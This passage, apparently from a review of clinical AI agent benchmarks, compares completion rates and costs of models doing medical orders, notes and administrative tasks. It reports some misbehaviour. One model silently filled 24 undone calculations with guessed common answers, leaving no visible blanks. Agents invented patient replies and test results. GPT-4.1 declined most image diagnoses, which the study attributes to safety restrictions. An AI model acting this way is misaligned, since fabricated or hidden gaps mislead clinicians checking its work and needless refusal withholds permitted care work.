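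Liu and colleagues examined the causes of each type of failure for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In most reasoning failures, the agent took the right approach but left out a required detail, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. In most failures to act, the agent included an order in its note but never placed it, as with Mrs. Ortega's blood test. Most documentation failures resulted from earlier errors in the task, as when the adrenal plan repeated the mistaken diagnosis. In most retrieval failures, the agent never ran the necessary search.

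These causes have different remedies. Software could compare a finished note with the orders in the record and flag any referral that was written down but never ordered. A missing safety warning is harder to catch, because somebody has to know that the plan needs one. When a note accurately reports a bad decision, better writing would do little to help.

Documentation made up 28.1 percent of GPT-5.5's failures but only 13.4 percent of Grok-4.20's. A simple explanation is that GPT-5.5 made fewer reasoning errors, so documentation errors take up a larger share of its total. GPT-5.5 had fewer failures than Opus 4.6 in every subcategory. Liu and colleagues instead suggest that stronger agents attempt fuller notes and lose marks for omissions that weaker agents avoid by writing very little. That is hard to reconcile with a rubric that requires specific content, since a short note should miss more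 of it.

A direct comparison suggests that the two models differ more in care than in medical knowledge. Opus 4.6 sometimes contradicted the chart. In one task, it said a patient was not taking a proton-pump inhibitor, a drug that reduces stomach acid, although the record listed one, pantoprazole. In others, it replaced a number the checklist required with a general description. GPT-5.5 more often quoted the value and covered every item on a list, such as all the laboratory tests in a work-up. The two reached wrong conclusions at similar rates, and Opus 4.6 did better on eight tasks, where GPT-5.5 made the same kinds of mistakes.

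### Does searching the chart more help?

GPT-5.5 made 41.9 tool calls per task, compared with 25.2 for Claude Opus 4.6. The difference was clear on the tasks where GPT-5.5 did better, and Liu and colleagues suggest that deeper searching helped it get the facts right. This is plausible because an agent has to retrieve a result, such as a potassium level, before it can report it accurately.

Among the other models, those that made more calls did not tend to complete more tasks. GPT-5.4 made 39.8 calls per task, almost as many as GPT-5.5, and completed 27.7 percent of the tasks. Kimi-K2.6 made the most calls, 42.4 per task, and completed 17.0 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 29.3 percent with 16.2 calls per task. The correlation between calls and pass@1 is about 0.3 across all 12 models and zero when GPT-5.5 is excluded.

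A count of calls also includes both useful and useless searches. In the adrenal run, the agent tried one diagnosis code after another and got no results, while a single search of the notes found the answer. To test whether searching improves results, researchers would have to vary how many searches the same model is allowed.

### Decisions over a hospital stay

*CLINENV* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests the series of decisions that a hospital patient needs as the illness changes. It draws on 3,509 real admissions to one American academic medical centre. A language model divided each admission into stages that end with decisions, such as starting a drug, performing a procedure or settling on the final diagnoses. The test contains 9,297 stages and 26,043 decisions.

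At the start of a stage, the agent has no information about the patient. It can query four simulated sources: the patient, a nurse, the laboratory and records of earlier admissions. It then submits its decisions, and code compares them with what the hospital recorded. A drug closely related to the recorded one earns part of a point, but starting a drug that the hospital stopped earns nothing. The software gives the agent the number of decisions of each kind to submit, a hint that a doctor on a ward doesn't get.

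The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's submissions that were correct) with recall (the share of the required items that it submitted). A perfect match scores 1. In June 2026, GPT-5.4 scored highest of seven models, at 0.306. It scored 0.51 on stages that required only diagnoses and 0.17 on those that required drugs or procedures. It scored 0.097 on medications alone.

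Some of these medication errors were basic. GPT-5.4 chose correctly between starting, stopping, switching and adjusting a drug in 56 percent of medication decisions, and the best model did so in 73 percent. Because 79 percent of the recorded decisions were starts, an agent that always answered "start" would have beaten all seven models on this measure. Choosing the drug was even harder. Lu and colleagues found that models often proposed a plausible class of treatment but seldom the specific drug the hospital used.

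Scores also fell as the stay went on. GPT-5.4's score on drug and procedure decisions dropped from 0.21 at the first such stage to below 0.03 by the fourth. The number of questions it asked rose from about four per stage to more than fifty, but it still learned only about 45 percent of the key facts. Lu and colleagues conclude that late-stage reasoning, rather than access to information, limits the agents. They base this partly on the finding that the share of facts an agent found had almost no correlation with its score (0.08).

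The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. GPT-5.4 found 89 percent of the key facts available from the nurse but only 25 percent of those from the laboratory. Many drug decisions depend on laboratory results, so the agent's failure to gather information is also a problem.

The scores are also low partly because, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, the test measures agreement with what one hospital did, so another reasonable treatment can count as a miss. Two good doctors might choose different antibiotics, for example. The study did not score a second physician on the same cases, so it is unclear how far below 1 a competent physician would fall. The decline in scores over a hospital stay and the gap between diagnosis and treatment scores are more informative than the absolute numbers, although later decisions may also be harder for anyone to predict.

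### Training a small model to write orders

The studies so far mostly tested general-purpose models. *CAREAgent* (Hou, Huai and colleagues, 2026) trained a model specifically to write orders, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The model had to produce complete orders with the dose, route, frequency and duration of each drug, along with a reason and a priority. It had two tools, a search function and a clinical assessment function.

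The model first learned to imitate 21,971 examples in which an agent assessed a patient, called real tools and chose suitable orders. It was then trained on 3,509 harder cases, with rewards for correct format, sound reasoning and correct orders. On two test sets from the same sources as the training data, training raised its F1 score, on a scale of 0 to 100, from 28.22 to 31.75 and from 19.56 to 23.75. On ClinicalBench, which it had not seen in training, its score rose from 17.68 to 31.86.

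The results depended heavily on the kind of training example. When Hou and colleagues trained the model on examples written from templates, without real tool calls, it did worse than the untrained model on two of the three test sets. On the first, its score fell from 28.22 to 12.98. Only about 9 percent of its orders matched the reference, so learning the form of an order from artificial cases seems to have led it to produce too many.

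Even the better-trained model proposed far too many orders. On the first test set, it found 52 percent of the reference orders, but only 27 percent of its own orders matched one. Some of the rest may have been reasonable alternatives, since one language model extracted the reference orders from the charts and another judged the matches. A doctor would still have to read and reject many of them. One clinician compared 100 of the trained model's outputs with those of two other agent designs and rated the trained model best for completeness, feasibility, accuracy and safety. Hou and colleagues nonetheless say it falls short of experienced clinicians and should support their decisions, not replace them.

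The experiment shows that training can help a small model, but it doesn't establish the method's limits. On unfamiliar cases, the model scored less than one point above the best rival, a medical research agent called MedResearcher-R1. The team tested no trained model above seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

### How much have newer models improved?

*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a broader test, provides the clearest comparison of models released since May 2026. It gives agents raw medical data and a text-based command line. The first version, from June 2026, had 54 tasks in seven categories, and GPT-5.5 scored highest, at about 42 percent. The October version has 75 tasks in nine categories, so its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

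In that version, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 57.3 percent of the tasks with one attempt per task. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each completed 50.7 percent, GPT-6 Sol 41.3 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol 34.7 percent and Claude Opus 5 32.0 percent. The 25-point gain from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that PhysicianBench's results from May may understate what agents can do now. Opus 5.5 completed 43 tasks for $354, and Sonnet 5.5 completed 38 for $136.

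None of the nine categories involves placing orders. In four, the agent interprets chest CT scans, knee MRI scans or slides of body tissue, and in two it builds statistical models. Only one category, correcting chest X-ray reports, is close to ordinary documentation. The agent receives a draft with deliberate errors, such as a finding on the wrong side, and must correct it using the images and any earlier studies, without adding new findings. It passes if an LLM judge, voting five times, finds no clinically significant error at least three times.

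GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each corrected six of the ten reports, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each corrected five, GPT-6 Sol corrected four and Opus 5 corrected three. Newer models were not consistently better. Opus 5.5 corrected two more reports than Opus 5, but GPT-6 Sol corrected two fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol, and with only ten reports a difference of two is weak evidence. Some agents replaced an error with a new false finding.

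Notes and forms depend on facts from patient records, so the benchmark's questions about those records are also relevant. Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly, whether it received them in five groups or all at once. Opus 5 answered 48 correctly in groups but only 27 all at once. In the combined task, it left 24 calculations undone and filled in the most common answers from its training examples, so a person checking a form completed this way would see no blanks where the work was missing.

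A more recent test includes both orders and notes, and its scores are lower. *TeleMedBench* (November 2026) has 996 online consultations with simulated patients. The agent must question the patient, respond to concerns, choose a plan, and file the orders, referrals, follow-up and note. To pass a case, it must do well on clinical decisions, consultation quality and tool use. No model configuration passed more than 25.0 percent of cases.

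Models with strong scores for clinical decisions still failed most consultations in *TeleMedBench*. They gave patients inaccurate information, left tool calls incomplete or wrote notes that did not meet the requirements. The result does not show whether agents have improved since PhysicianBench, because the two benchmarks use different tasks and grading. But it suggests that higher scores on medical questions may not bring a similar improvement in completed paperwork.

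### Which orders and notes agents complete most often

Agents do best when they have to place a single order and the instruction gives the threshold, dose and code. The MedAgentBench scores above 90 percent come from such tasks. When agents have to choose the action themselves, their results vary with the type of work. The table gives pass@1 scores from Liu and colleagues (May 2026) and an average calculated from their 12 models.

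| Kind of task | Tasks | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Average of 12 models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-up of a disease or abnormal finding | 34 | 54.9 | 38.2 | 23 |
| Interpretation of a result or image | 13 | 46.2 | 43.6 | 24 |
| Medication prescribing | 26 | 41.0 | 28.2 | 19 |
| Treatment planning | 27 | 40.7 | 21.0 | 16 |

Agents were better at deciding what to investigate than how to treat. A work-up often follows a standard list of tests, while a treatment plan has to fit the patient's other illnesses and drugs. The gap was largest for Opus 4.6, whose completion rate was about twice as high on interpretation tasks as on treatment plans. Prescribing and treatment planning were about equally hard for GPT-5.5.

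Results by specialty are less certain. On the project page, GPT-5.5 scores 59.0 percent in endocrinology and 29.2 percent in nephrology and urology, but the second group has only eight tasks, so passing or failing one more in every run would change the score by 12.5 points.

Of all order types, agents did worst on the medication decisions in ClinEnv, especially late in a hospital stay. GPT-5.4 scored 0.10 on drugs there, compared with 0.38 on procedures. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because a procedure can earn partial credit if it is in the same general group as the recorded one, while a drug decision with the wrong action earns nothing. The heparin and ondansetron errors suggest that agents may be particularly weak at stopping drugs, but two examples don't establish an error rate.

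The evidence on notes is thinner. In October 2026, agents corrected between 30 and 60 percent of faulty X-ray reports, but they did not have to write the drafts. Many PhysicianBench tasks require a full note or plan, but Liu and colleagues report each type's share of failures, not the percentage of notes that passed. The benchmark does not yet cover discharge summaries, so its 46 percent pass rate is weak evidence of how often an agent could prepare Mrs. Ortega's discharge.

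## When does an agent do better than a single model call, and what does it cost?

An agent does better than a single model call when the task depends on something the call lacks, such as a calculator or the contents of a chart too long for one prompt. When software can put everything relevant into the prompt, a single call usually does about as well or better and uses far fewer tokens. A single call only returns text, so placing an order requires an agent or other software that acts on the model's answer. The comparisons below therefore come mostly from tasks that both designs can attempt, such as making a diagnosis, summarising a chart or answering questions about it.

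### The same model with and without an agent

*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM agents with the underlying model on its own. The agents were versions of OpenManus, an open-source framework with tools for browsing the web, running code and editing text. Every version ran on Meta's Llama-4 Maverick, so differences from Llama-4 alone reflect the agent's design.

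One of their tests was AgentClinic, a simulated consultation in which the system under test plays the doctor, and other models play the patient and supply test results. The doctor has up to 20 turns to reach a diagnosis. The team used 214 cases written from medical board exam questions (MedQA) and 200 from real hospital records (MIMIC). Plain Llama-4 also holds a conversation here, so the baseline is several model calls rather than one. The agent adds a loop of up to five steps within each turn before it speaks.

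In the other main test, MedAgentsBench, the baseline is closer to a true single call because it answers each question directly. The test has 862 multiple-choice questions, each of which fewer than half of a panel of models had answered correctly.

| Test | System | Correct (%) | Tokens per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic, exam cases | Llama-4 | 51.4 | 14,576 | 32.2 |
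| | OpenManus, unmodified | 48.1 | 92,954 | 39.0 |
| | OpenManus, physician-assistant prompt | 56.5 | 142,316 | 54.6 |
| | OpenManus, same prompt, more tool use | 60.3 | 168,957 | 68.9 |
| AgentClinic, hospital cases | Llama-4 | 21.0 | 14,885 | 25.0 |
| | OpenManus, physician-assistant prompt | 28.0 | 184,227 | 102.2 |
| MedAgentsBench | Llama-4 | 23.2 | 276 | 0.08 |
| | OpenManus, unmodified | 30.3 | 29,150 | 20.0 |

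On the exam cases, the unmodified agent used six times as many tokens as Llama-4 and got fewer diagnoses right. The best version gained 8.9 points, or 19 more patients out of 214, but the difference was not statistically significant. It made 2,049 web searches, nearly ten per case. The gain on the hospital cases was not significant either. (The article's text gives Llama-4 24.0 percent there, but its results table and its stated gain of seven points both fit 21.0.)

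On MedAgentsBench, the agent scored 7.1 points higher than a single Llama-4 call, a significant gain, but used about 106 times as many tokens. GPT-4.1 answered 28.8 percent of the questions correctly in a single call of about 274 tokens, and the agent's small lead over it was not significant. Switching from Llama-4 to GPT-4.1 would therefore have given most of the improvement without an agent. The time ratio on this test is not very informative, because 0.08 seconds per question probably reflects many questions processed in parallel.

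The agent scored 8.6 percent and Llama-4 5.0 percent on a set of very hard biology and medicine questions, again not a significant difference. A version with a tool for medical images did about as well as Llama-4 on 120 image-based cases, scoring 2.5 points higher when the images came at the start and 0.8 points lower when the doctor had to ask for them.

These results are weak evidence about current agents that do paperwork. None of the tasks involved filing an order or completing a form, and Llama-4 is now a weak model. In November 2026, it ranked 109th of 111 on Vals AI's *MedScribe* (2026), a leaderboard for drafting clinical notes. The AgentClinic comparison with GPT-4.1 is also uninformative. GPT-4.1 got 1.4 percent of the exam cases right. It gave no diagnosis in more than 93 percent of the picture cases, which the team attributes to the model's safety restrictions.

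### The price of one more correct answer

Suppose each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. A batch of *N* attempts costs *Nc* and produces about *Np* successes, so the cost per completed task is *c*/*p*. This is also the expected cost of retrying one task until it succeeds, which takes 1/*p* attempts on average, if every retry has the same chance of success and recognising a success costs nothing.

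Neither assumption holds in clinical work. Agents fail some tasks on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 failed about 38 of PhysicianBench's 100 tasks in all three attempts. Someone also has to check the draft against the chart to know whether it succeeded. *c*/*p* is therefore best read as the average model cost per success over a batch.

A buyer who already has a cheaper system needs to know the cost per additional success. If the agent costs *c*₁ and succeeds at rate *p*₁, and the simpler system costs *c*₀ and succeeds at rate *p*₀, this is (*c*₁ − *c*₀)/(*p*₁ − *p*₀). On the exam cases, the best agent used 154,381 more tokens per case than the simpler system and its success rate was 0.089 higher, so it used about 1.7 million more tokens per additional correct diagnosis.

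| Test | Tokens per correct answer, Llama-4 | Tokens per correct answer, best agent | Tokens per additional correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentClinic, exam cases | 28,000 | 280,000 | 1.7 million |
| AgentClinic, hospital cases | 71,000 | 658,000 | 2.4 million |
| MedAgentsBench | 1,200 | 96,000 | 0.4 million |

The average of 280,000 tokens per correct diagnosis understates how many tokens the agent uses for each diagnosis it adds, because the average includes the many correct diagnoses that Llama-4 would have made anyway. The estimate of 1.7 million tokens per extra correct diagnosis is also uncertain. If the true gain were two points, each extra diagnosis would take 7.7 million tokens, and if there were no gain, the agent would use more tokens without adding any correct diagnoses.

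Vals AI lists Llama 4 Maverick at $0.22 per million input tokens and $0.88 per million output tokens, so 1.7 million tokens cost between about $0.38 and $1.53. That would be a low price for a correct diagnosis if the gain were real. The stronger objections to this agent are that the gain is doubtful and the waiting time doubles.

The cost per additional success is also a break-even price. If each failure costs a clinic an amount *F* to put right, the better system saves *F* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) per task and costs *c*₁ − *c*₀ more, so it saves money overall when *F* is greater than the cost per additional success. The October 2026 results of HealthAgentBench show how far the cost per additional success can be from the average cost per completed task. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $8.23 per completed task and Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $3.58, but Opus 5.5 completed five more tasks for an extra $218, or about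 $44 each. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, Opus 5.5 is worth the extra money only when redoing a failed task takes the physician more than about 17 minutes. This threshold is uncertain because it is based on a difference of five tasks in a single run.

### Invented answers and a filter

Liu, Carrero and colleagues also read the agents' reasoning and dialogue for two kinds of hallucination. In one, the agent asked the patient a question and then assumed the reply. In the other, it made up the result of a test it had never requested. A filter that called Llama-4 checked what the agent was about to say. The team counted a hallucination as blocked if the doctor's words to the patient did not treat it as fact.

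| | Unmodified agent | Agent with most tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, exam cases | 728 | 461 |
| Blocked | 532 (73%) | 367 (80%) |
| Cases with at least one unblocked | 149 of 214 | 77 of 214 |
| Hallucinations, hospital cases | 788 | 525 |
| Blocked | 574 (73%) | 447 (85%) |
| Cases with at least one unblocked | 138 of 200 | 67 of 200 |

The article's abstract gives a more favorable figure, that safeguards filtered 89.9 percent of hallucinations. This appears to be the overall reduction between the two versions of the agent rather than the filter's catch rate. In the text, hallucinations across both sets fall from the 1,516 that the unmodified agent produced to 155 that remained in the refined agent, a reduction of 89.8 percent. The refined agent invented fewer facts, and the filter also caught a larger share of them. Over both sets, the filter caught about 83 percent of the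 refined agent's 986 hallucinations. The detailed counts also leave 172 unblocked, not 155.

Even in the best version, about a third of cases contained an invented fact that got through. The diagnoses in those cases were not significantly less accurate. The team suggests this may be because an invented fact led the agent to gather more information. In a patient's note, though, an invented potassium level would be an error even if the diagnosis were right. The study reports no count of invented facts for Llama-4 without the agent, so it can't show whether the agent loop made them more common.

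### Why a review found gains of 53 points

*AI Agents in Clinical Medicine*, a 2025 systematic review, seems to contradict these modest results. It searched the literature up to August 2025 and included 20 peer-reviewed studies that compared agents with ordinary language models. The agents were more accurate in all 20. In the studies of a single agent with tools, the median gain was 53 percentage points.

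The tasks explain much of the difference. The review found agents particularly effective for discrete jobs such as calculating doses and retrieving evidence, where a model without tools is at a severe disadvantage. The later review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes how Goodell and colleagues tested agents on clinical calculations. Purpose-built calculators cut the share of wrong answers from 88 to 16 percent for agents using a LLaMA model and from 64 to 4.8 percent for agents using a GPT model. Hospital software has long done such calculations with ordinary code.

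*AgentMD* used a model to turn published research into 2,164 working risk calculators, then let an agent choose which to apply. The agent got 87.7 percent of risk questions right, compared with 40.9 percent for GPT-4 alone. In cancer care, *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* measured how many of 109 expected statements appeared in treatment plans for 20 patients. The agent produced 87.2 percent of them, compared with 30.3 percent for GPT-4 alone. Without tools, GPT-4 sometimes replied that it could not solve the case, or wrongly assumed that the cancer had progressed.

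These experiments show that the tools are valuable, but not whether it helps to let a model decide when to use them. In Mr. Hale's cholesterol case, a programmer could have written a fixed pipeline that always calculates his risk and passes the result to a single model call. An agent becomes more useful when nobody can tell in advance which of 2,164 calculators a patient needs. OpenManus had no such advantage on MedAgentsBench, because the questions already contained the facts and Llama-4 could attempt all of them without help.

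The median of 53 points is also an unreliable forecast for a new project. The outcomes differed too much for the reviewers to pool them, several studies used synthetic data, and researchers may be less likely to publish studies of agents that fail. The older baseline models were weaker at arithmetic and at recalling guidelines than models from late 2026.

### When the chart fits in the prompt

A fairer test gives the single call the same information as the agent. *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) did this with 100 invented patients whose charts covered several visits. The first condition put the relevant chart contents into a single call. The second gave the same contents to an agent with 13 record-system tools and up to 40 actions. The third gave an agent only the patient's number and left it to search. Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the agent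 loop, and comparing the last two shows the effect of searching.

The table shows GPT 5.3's results. All scores run from 0 to 1, though the measures differ between tasks.

| Task | Single call, chart supplied | Agent, chart supplied | Agent, own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the diagnoses across all visits | 0.705 | 0.661 | 0.841 |
| Summarise the chart | 0.342 | 0.196 | 0.142 |
| Find the evidence for a diagnosis | 0.826 | 0.668 | 0.674 |
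| Work out the question behind a vague imaging order | 0.519 | 0.505 | 0.521 |

For summaries, the task closest to writing a note, the single call scored more than twice as high as the searching agent. Mistral Large and Llama 4 Scout showed the same pattern. On tasks other than diagnosis lists, the agent scored lower than the single call in all nine pairings of model and task. Some of the gap came from runs that scored zero because they never returned a readable answer. Failed runs used an average of 145,000 input tokens, compared with 60,000 for successful ones.

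The searching agents were better at assembling a list of diagnoses over several visits, with all three models scoring 0.14 to 0.34 higher than in a single call. This fits the idea that searching helps when the evidence is scattered. However, Llama 4 Scout scored lowest of the three in a single call (0.554) and highest as a searching agent (0.894), which may be because the tools presented the diagnoses in a form that was easy to copy. If so, the gain is weaker evidence of better reasoning. Park and colleagues tested only one agent design and warn that others may behave differently.

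The result was similar on real charts. For *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write questions a doctor might ask when admitting a patient, with answers drawn from the records of 68 Stanford patients. Physicians reviewed the questions and answers, and the team kept 508 questions. The team then measured what share of the facts in the reviewed answers each system found. Claude Opus 4.7 found 78 percent when software filled its context window with the most recent notes, and about 70 percent when it searched the records as an agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 68 percent with the recent notes and about 64 percent as an agent.

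The cheapest good method was an automatic search, in which ordinary software picked the 50 passages closest in meaning to the question and passed them to a single model call. Across models, this found at least as many facts as the long prompt with 69 percent fewer tokens, and the agents found no more than it did. Cahoon and colleagues estimate that, at Opus 4.7's prices, it would cut the cost per question by 86 percent, from about $1.92 to $0.27, and save about $837 over the whole benchmark. All of the methods, including the long prompt and the agents, still left out facts much more often than they invented them.

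### Where searching in steps helps

The case for agents is stronger when an answer depends on years of events. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a Munich hospital that treats multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that patients can live with for many years. Oncologists used the charts of 100 patients to answer 469 questions, and a senior specialist settled disagreements. The agent, which used gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the experts 79.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for the same model given as much of the record as its context window could hold.

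The agent's gain was 1.0 point on questions about facts found in a single record, 3.9 points on questions about the order of events, and 9.4 points on questions that required applying criteria to several documents, such as whether a patient was eligible for a treatment. Only the 9.4-point gain was statistically significant. For the ten patients with the longest records, the agent led by 13.5 points, but ten patients are too few to estimate the effect precisely. Even on the hardest questions, where it helped most, the agent agreed with the experts only 65.1 percent of the time.

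Much of the improvement might have been possible without a loop. The agent had a library of written instructions for different kinds of question, such as how to judge whether the disease had progressed. Without the library, its score fell to 76.6 percent, less than a point above the full-record prompt. Removing the calculators, the search filters, the memory or the advance plan lowered the score by at most 0.4 points each. A single call could also use written instructions, so a hospital should try adding them to the prompt before building an agent.

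*ClinSeekAgent* (2026) found a smaller benefit from searching long records. On records shorter than 30,000 tokens, its agent did about as well as a prompt containing the record. On records longer than 250,000 tokens, the agent scored 1.3 and 2.1 points higher in two comparisons. The prompt could hold only 100,000 tokens, so it left out the oldest part of these records. A model with a million-token window would have kept more, though it might still have missed the relevant line.

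Agents gained much more on questions that required querying a clinical database. In *Ascent* (2026), a fixed pipeline of three calls answered about half of the questions correctly. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek models scored 27 points higher on one database format and 20 points higher on another. Working in a loop helps here because the agent can inspect the tables, run a query and correct it after seeing the results. Asking the agent to review its own work increased tool calls by 27 percent on average but did not consistently improve accuracy.

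An agent's advantage also depends on the model. The model has to be capable enough to run the loop, and in *Ascent*, gpt-oss did no better as an agent than the fixed pipeline. But a model that handles long charts well may need the loop less. Moll and colleagues tested five models, and the agent's advantage was smaller for the two that had done best without it. Neither explanation fits GPT-5.4's result in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* (2026), which tested how six models changed their answers when details of a case changed. Tools reduced wrong-direction answers by 6 to 30 points for five of the models, but by only 3 points for GPT-5.4, which had been wrong 93 percent of the time without tools. Because a result for one model may not hold for another, a hospital needs to test both designs on its own tasks.

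### Drafting a visit note in one call

A single model call is well suited to writing a note from a recorded visit, because the transcript fits easily in the prompt. In its test, Vals AI gives each model a transcript and a template and asks for a note covering the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan. Vals AI doesn't mention any tools in its description of the test. The transcripts are synthetic but based on real notes, and medical scribes and a physician assistant wrote the test's checklists.

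Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on 19 November 2026 with 91.43 percent, but many cheaper models came close. The last column below prices every token at the model's output rate, so the true cost is lower.

| Model | Score (%) | Tokens per note | Time | Cost at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.43 | 65,370 | 7 min 22 s | $1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.10 | 58,590 | 5 min 7 s | $0.59 |
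| Claude Opus 5 | 90.98 | 16,750 | 1 min 17 s | $0.42 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 90.16 | 18,640 | 1 min 24 s | $0.02 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.91 | 16,820 | 2 min 34 s | $0.84 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.50 | 16,530 | 21 s | $0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.22 | 7,070 | 25 s | $0.01 |

Opus 5.5 scored less than half a point higher than Opus 5 and took almost six times as long. Inkling 2 Small came within 1.3 points of the top score for two cents or less. These score differences are too small to matter, since the LLM judge agreed with the majority of human graders on only 80.5 percent of 180 checks. The judge had also been stricter than people about details in the wrong section, and Vals AI tried to correct this by changing the judge's instructions.

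A single call can also be slow and use many tokens. Newer models often write out long reasoning before they answer, and seven minutes is a long wait for a doctor between patients. (Vals AI's description limits models to 30,000 output tokens, so the two highest token counts either include something else or reflect a higher limit.)

The best model scored 91 percent, but its average note still fails about five of roughly 60 checks, assuming the score is a simple share of checks passed and the three notes behind the 180 checks are typical. The score therefore does not show how many notes are ready to sign. Most models did slightly worse on the plan, the section with prescriptions, referrals and follow-up. Longer notes also tended to score higher, which rewards completeness but gives the doctor more to read.

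The leaderboard doesn't test the work an agent would do after the note is written. In its sample visit, the doctor prescribes an allergy medicine, Zyrtec-D, and the model only has to record this in the note. It doesn't have to create the prescription or check the rest of the chart. A sensible design could use one model call for the note and an agent or a fixed pipeline for the resulting orders.

### Caching and smaller models

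An agent's cost rises less than its token count, because the harness resends the same history at every turn and cached tokens are cheaper. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) measured this on a task outside medicine, matching passages of classical texts with their translations. The agent read 75 million input tokens, about 36 times as many as the 2.1 million read by direct calls. But about 85 percent of the agent's input came from the cache, and output volumes were similar, so the agent cost $2.03, less than twice the $1.16 for direct calls. The median time per text was 80 seconds with the agent and 56 seconds with direct calls.

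Caching would also lower the OpenManus cost figures. Suppose that nearly all of the best agent's tokens were input, that 85 percent came from the cache at a tenth of the normal price, and that Llama-4 used on its own had no caching. The agent's cost per exam case would then fall from about 12 times Llama-4's to less than three times. The cost of an extra correct diagnosis would fall from 1.7 million to about 0.28 million full-price tokens.

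Using a smaller model can save more than removing the agent. In *ClinTraceBench* (2026), models answered 6,271 questions about patients' histories with the full context in the prompt. A Claude Haiku model scored 0.706 for $25.76, while the larger Claude Sonnet scored 0.698 for $106.21, about four times as much.

On harder agent tasks, the larger model often does improve results. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), a general benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 70.8 percent of the tasks in all three trials (pass^3), compared with 48.4 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. *Claw-Eval* also reports the cost per task solved in all three trials, calculated as three times the cost of one run divided by pass^3. This was $0.31 for Gemini 3 Flash and $2.67 for Opus 4.6, almost nine times as much. Each additional task reliably solved by using Opus 4.6 instead of Gemini 3 Flash cost about $7.80, the price of about three minutes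 of a physician's time at $150 an hour.

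## How do errors in single steps become failed tasks?

A clinical task usually fails if one required step goes wrong and nobody corrects it, so an agent can get nearly every step right and still fail most of its tasks. In the simplest model, a task has *n* steps that each succeed independently with probability *p*, so the chance that every step succeeds is *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
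|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time completes only 36 percent of 20-step tasks. To complete 90 percent of them, it needs to get each step right about 99.5 percent of the time.

Real agents can do worse or better than this model predicts, because one mistake can cause others and an agent that notices a mistake can sometimes fix it. HealthAdminBench allows a rough test of the model because it grades each part of a task separately.

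### Insurers' websites, charts and faxes

Bedi and colleagues designed HealthAdminBench, released in April 2026, after watching hospital staff work for more than 100 hours. It simulates a patient record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. Its 135 tasks cover prior authorization (60), denied claims (60) and orders for medical equipment (15). The tasks contain 1,698 subtasks in total, and an agent passes a task only if it completes every subtask in it. The patients are synthetic, and the simulation leaves out obstacles such as login codes and session timeouts.

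*The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can’t Yet Solve* (Handler, 2026) describes a typical authorization task. The agent opens the chart, finds the diagnosis and procedure codes, and downloads the clinical documents. It then fills in the insurer's form, attaches the documents and submits the request. Finally, it returns to the chart and records the confirmation.

The team tested five models in its own harness. It also tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in their developers' computer-use software, for a total of seven configurations. In the main test, the agents saw only screenshots and received general guidance on using the websites.

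| Agent | Subtasks (%) | All tasks (%) | Prior authorization (%) | Denied claims (%) | Equipment orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's software | 78.4 | 36.3 | 38.3 | 25.0 | 73.3 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI's software | 82.8 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 18.3 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57.5 | 15.6 | 18.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4 | 14.8 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 62.0 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 5.0 | 33.3 |
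| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.5 | 11.9 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.6 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 13.3 |

The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5.4 completed 36 tasks in OpenAI's software but only 8 in the team's harness. Denied claims were hard for every agent. They often require the agent to find the relevant facts and then judge whether to write off, resubmit or appeal the claim.

The two leading agents rarely failed to find information. They had more trouble with clinical reasoning and with the actions that finish a task, such as submitting a form or clearing a case from the worklist.

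| Kind of subtask | Number | Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's software (%) | GPT-5.4, OpenAI's software (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information retrieval | 419 | 96.5 | 96.1 |
| Document handling | 149 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Form completion | 292 | 88.9 | 84.9 |
| Documentation | 515 | 74.3 | 84.4 |
| Final actions | 200 | 70.7 | 66.2 |
| Clinical reasoning | 123 | 61.3 | 77.0 |

### Guidance, screen data and training

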